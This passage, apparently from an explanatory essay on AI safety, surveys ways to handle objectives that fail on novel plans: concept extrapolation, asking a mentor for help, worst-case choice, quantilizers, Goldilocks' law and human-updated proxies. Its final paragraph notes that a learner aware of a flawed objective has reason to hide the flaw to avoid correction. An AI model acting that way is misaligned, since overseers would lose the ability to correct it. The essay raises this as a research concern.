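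It is also difficult to sort relevant novelty from irrelevant novelty. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan points out that the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a new record length almost every day. Each new length is outside the data, so any value could in principle reverse at the next block. Armstrong agrees that this kind of novelty is constant, but he would ignore the possibility of a reversal unless people's behaviour hinted at one. He also admits that it takes human judgement to see that the blockchain's length matters less than, say, everyone losing consciousness.

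Armstrong's partial answer came out of experiments with images. Each training image shows the same digit twice, one above the other. Hundreds of features could explain the label, because each curve of each digit is enough to tell a zero from a one, though a person sees only the top digit and the bottom digit as candidates. If the system then comes across unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it needs to resolve whether the label depends on the top digit or the bottom one. If it comes across digits whose left and right halves don't match, it needs to resolve a different ambiguity. An optimizer could run the same check on its own plans before carrying them out, by looking for features that occur together in the training data but separately in its highest-ranked plans. This would pick out smiles and happiness, but only if the system represents them as separate features.

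### Asking for help

Li, Littman and Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning in 2008. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol that means "I don't know", and a person supplies the answer. The learner may output the symbol only a limited number of times, and the limit usually grows as a polynomial in the number of dimensions.

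If the hypotheses are linear and people answer exactly, the system needs to ask about at most *n* plans, where *n* is the number of features. The hypotheses agree about every plan in the span of the cases people have already judged, so any plan they disagree about lies outside that span, and judging it adds a dimension. In the example, the training data cover one of two dimensions, so the system needs to ask only once, perhaps about ten smiles without happiness. After that it can score every plan, including plans unlike any it has seen. An alarm that goes off for nearly every plan today may therefore stop after a few answers, which is a strong reply to the worry that the system would ask too many questions.

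The reply works only for simple hypotheses. If the system starts with a million unrelated hypotheses, each answer may rule out just one of them, so the system could need to ask 999,999 questions. Taylor and colleagues report that efficient methods exist only for small finite sets and for linear hypotheses with few dimensions. If none of the hypotheses is correct, even the linear case can become intractable. Szita and Szepesvári designed a version of the framework for this situation in 2011, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. If that number doubled with each feature, 100 features would require about 10³⁰ labels.

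Later work deals with irreversible errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of situations. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor.

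Plaut and colleagues assume throughout that copying the mentor's action from one situation is nearly as safe as asking again in a similar one. Their first result is that, despite this assumption, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes one of two actions safe in each, so the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 100 questions over a million steps will have to guess in about 99% of the sections. If half its guesses are wrong, it will make roughly half a million mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 4 in a million.

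The positive result also assumes that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues have the agent follow an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. A situation counts as unfamiliar if it is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero, and so does the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

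Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions close off options forever. If situations have *n* dimensions and the agent takes *T* steps, the number of questions grows no faster than *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constant factors gives these figures:

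| Dimensions | Share of a million steps with a question | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

In 100 dimensions, the guarantee allows the agent to ask almost every time. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" for large *n*, and expect that giving the agent some data at the start would improve it considerably. The bound is an upper limit, so an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. But it makes Soares's worry precise, because wind and elevation count as dimensions unless somebody removes them.

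The agent needs a perfect measure of how far apart situations are, though it doesn't need to know how to represent them. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a good measure has to put them far apart. Getting such cases right requires some of the knowledge about values that the agent was supposed to get from the mentor.

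An alarm based on distance can catch an error that all the hypotheses share. An alarm based on disagreement would miss such an error, as when all the reward models in an ensemble scored lists too highly, because the hypotheses agree. The distance alarm would still go off if a list-filled answer was unlike anything the mentor had approved. However, the formal guarantee holds only if the known class contains the mentor's way of acting.

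If every useful plan is new, the agent has to keep asking the mentor, who has to know the answers. The guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so they don't ensure that it will find anything the mentor would have missed. Some plans are also harder to judge than to produce. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels and disguises its plagiarism, which a person could easily recognize with the novel and its source side by side but might never find by searching. They discuss training the system to submit, with each novel, a report listing the works it drew on, but they don't know what form a report should take to reveal offences that nobody has thought of.

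When no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proposes this because capable mentors can be expensive or impractical at scale. The guarantee covers situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and it weakens as unfamiliar situations become more frequent. A strong search for new plans would constantly produce unfamiliar situations. An agent that always declined to act in them would be safe, but it would never carry out the plans people built it to find.

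### Choosing for the worst case

A system can also act without asking if it picks a plan that no plausible hypothesis rates very badly. The strictest version of this rule ranks each plan by its lowest score. It leads back to equal numbers of smiles and happy people, the one point on the budget where A and B agree, because any other plan within the budget would have either fewer smiles, which lowers A's score, or fewer happy people, which lowers B's.

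The system could give up less by using a softer rule, such as requiring at least 2 points under each hypothesis and then maximizing the average. It could instead maximize the sum of the logarithms of the scores, which Armstrong suggests on AXRP as one way to combine rival accounts of what people value. The logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so the system never lets one hypothesis's score drop to zero to raise another's.

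| Rule | Smiles | Happy people | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| At least 2 from each, then highest average | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest sum of logarithms | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Highest worst case | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |

Armstrong argues for such mixtures on the grounds that people's values have diminishing returns. Hardly anyone could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers people might give lead to a world that contains both art and people. Likewise, nobody knows the right trade-off between liberty and freedom from pain, but a wide range of trade-offs would be very good. He calls the method a placeholder, and it fails when two hypotheses are direct opposites. For example, if a higher bank balance is better under one hypothesis and worse under the other, no balance scores well under both.

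How far a cautious system will go from familiar plans depends on which hypotheses it takes seriously. Every linear hypothesis that fits the training data, and gives a case with one smile and one happy person a score of 1, has the form

*tx*₁ + (1 − *t*)*x*₂,

where *x*₁ is the number of smiles, *x*₂ the number of happy people and *t* any number. This equals *x*₂ + *t*(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Whenever the two numbers differ, some value of *t* makes the score as low as you like. A system that considers every *t* therefore has to keep the numbers equal, however large its budget becomes. With more features the same reasoning confines it to the span of the training data. If every useful plan lies outside that span, the system will never choose one.

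Now suppose the system has ruled out every *t* below ½. Giving up one happy person allows two more smiles and changes the score by 3*t* − 1, which is positive for every remaining *t*. The system therefore chooses ten smiles and nobody happy, even under the most cautious rule. If *t* is really 0, that is the worst plan available. A cautious rule protects people only from plans that score badly under a hypothesis the system still considers plausible.

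Maximizing the lowest of several scores also doesn't protect anything that all the hypotheses omit, because the lowest score omits it too. Suppose people also care about privacy, each unit of it costs 1, and no hypothesis includes it. The cautious system spends its whole budget on smiles and happiness and leaves no privacy, just as a less cautious one would.

Bayesian learning is a natural way to decide what counts as plausible. The learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Plaut and colleagues mention that Hadfield-Menell and others (2017) use this approach for safety without asking anyone, while Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine it with requests for help. Plaut and colleagues think the approach needs initial beliefs that include the true account of the world, or something close to it, and a world simple enough to make the calculations feasible. A finite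 list of possible worlds meets both requirements, but they consider such a list unrealistic in many applications.

### Optimizing less

A system can limit the damage from bad value hypotheses by optimizing less hard for them. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans people ordinarily make, weighted by how often they make them. It ranks these plans by expected score and draws one at random from the top share *q*, keeping their relative frequencies. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer over the plans in that distribution.

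Drawing from the top share *q* makes each of those plans 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution and excludes all the others, so the average harm can be at most 1/*q* times as high. Suppose people choose among 1,000 equally common plans, and the plan with the highest score is a disaster. On average, people pick it once in 1,000 choices and a quantilizer with *q* = 10% picks it once in 100, while a maximizer picks it every time.

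The limit applies to any kind of harm, including kinds that no hypothesis covers. This gives quantilizers an advantage over asking about disagreements or choosing for the worst case, since neither helps when a value is missing from every hypothesis. The quantilizer's designers need to know only that ordinary plans rarely do much harm.

The price is a limit on how good the plans can be. If scores in the base distribution follow a bell curve, the top share has these averages:

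| *q* | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Limit on average harm, as a multiple of ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 |

Going from the first row to the last nearly doubles the improvement but loosens the limit on harm by a factor of 100. The plan that shifted 100 independent variables by one standard deviation each was ten standard deviations from the mean. Reaching plans that good would require a *q* of about 1 in 10²³, and a limit of 10²³ times the ordinary harm is worthless. A quantilizer also can't choose a useful plan that isn't in the base distribution, whatever the value of *q*.

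Repeated use also weakens the limit. A quantilizer that chooses each of ten steps separately, with *q* = 10%, can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Choosing the whole sequence at once avoids this but requires a base distribution over complete sequences.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies a smoother way to limit optimization and proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law. Its agent starts from an even mixture of the policies that would do best on average if nobody knew anything about the world or about people's values. The agent then chooses a new mixture that maximizes λ times the expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence from the starting mixture, where λ is the optimization pressure. A Boltzmann optimizer with power λ would produce the same mixture from the same start.

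According to the law, even a proxy with very little information about people's values can beat the best uninformed result at some λ above zero, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

For example, let the agent start with 1,000 equally likely policies of three kinds:

| Number of policies | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |

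At λ = 0 the average true value is 0.54. It rises to 0.63 at λ = 2, then falls to 0.56 at λ = 3, −0.22 at λ = 5, and −0.99 at λ = 10. The hundred good policies gain weight first because there are many of them, but the single bad one gains weight faster and eventually outweighs all of them combined.

The law doesn't show how to find the right λ. The designers see the proxy score, which rises the whole time, and the best λ depends on policies they may not know about. If the proxy gave the bad policy a score of 10 instead of 2, the best λ would be about 0.1 and the average true value would improve by only 0.001. The law also doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy has a good λ, because it assumes the designers can choose the proxy. Still, it explains why two common precautions can help, namely keeping a language model close to its pretrained version and stopping its training early. *Consequentialist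 Objectives and Catastrophe* treats both as ways of limiting capabilities, but notes that they also limit how much value a system can produce.

### Changing the objective along the way

The first three responses settle the objective, or the list of hypotheses, before the system acts or as questions come up. People could instead watch what the system does and replace its objective as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the human look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the robot's proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

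In the worst case, the robot is as wasteful as the basic model allows, and people can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately, which gains them nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an attribute missing from its proxy only to increase one that the proxy includes.

The scheme relies on each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much people gain when the attribute rises slightly, divided by how much of the shared resource the rise uses. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and weights them as people do, any small efficient gain in the proxy also benefits people, because it moves resources to where they do more good. This guarantee holds only near the current state, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to update its proxy. The scheme stops working once an omitted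 attribute is as sensitive as those included.

A second version also holds every attribute outside the proxy constant. If the proxy always pairs the most sensitive attributes with the least sensitive ones, the process converges to the best state for people. In the content recommender, the limit is on the sum of the squared levels, so the attribute with the lowest level is the most sensitive. Suppose revenue is at 8, engagement and diversity are at 4, and well-being is at 2. The levels add up to 18, and their squares add up to 100, which is the whole limit.

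| Proxy | Result | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and well-being | Both at 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Revenue and engagement | Both at 5 | 19.83 |
| Well-being and diversity | Both at 5 | 20 |

Each proxy in the table includes at most two of the four attributes, yet the system reaches the optimum with the last one. If it had kept any single proxy throughout, the total would have ended below 20.

Neth objects that people who could follow this scheme would have little reason to use a proxy, because they could already measure what the proxy was meant to save them from measuring. To choose the first pair, the site's designers have to know that well-being is low and revenue is high, and how much people would gain from a little more of each. Over time, they may have to measure every attribute, as well as true utility. The scheme also requires the robot to keep unmonitored attributes constant.

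The objection is decisive for attributes that nobody can measure, but many attributes are only expensive to measure. A site could survey its users' well-being a few times a year, though not for every ranking decision. For attributes like that, it is sensible to use a cheap proxy between surveys and make a correction after each one. But the surveys have to be frequent enough, and a more capable system needs them more often.

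Neth suggests a weaker rule, in which people start with the best proxy they can construct, stop the system when things seem to be getting worse, and then try to build a better proxy. This requires much less information, because people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, because things might get worse from the start.

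This response can protect values that nobody wrote down, provided that people notice the loss, because they don't need a list of hypotheses to watch the system or stop it. It can also reach very novel plans through small steps, with people judging each step before the next. But it can't help with a plan whose first visible effect is irreversible. People have time to stop the recommender because its total declines gradually from 20, but at the railway junction they see no sign of trouble until the crash.

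The system must also accept the change. Taylor and colleagues point out that a learner that knows its objective is defective has a reason to hide the defect, because it would probably achieve less of its current objective if people corrected the defect. For such a system, openness to correction is another variable that the objective leaves out.
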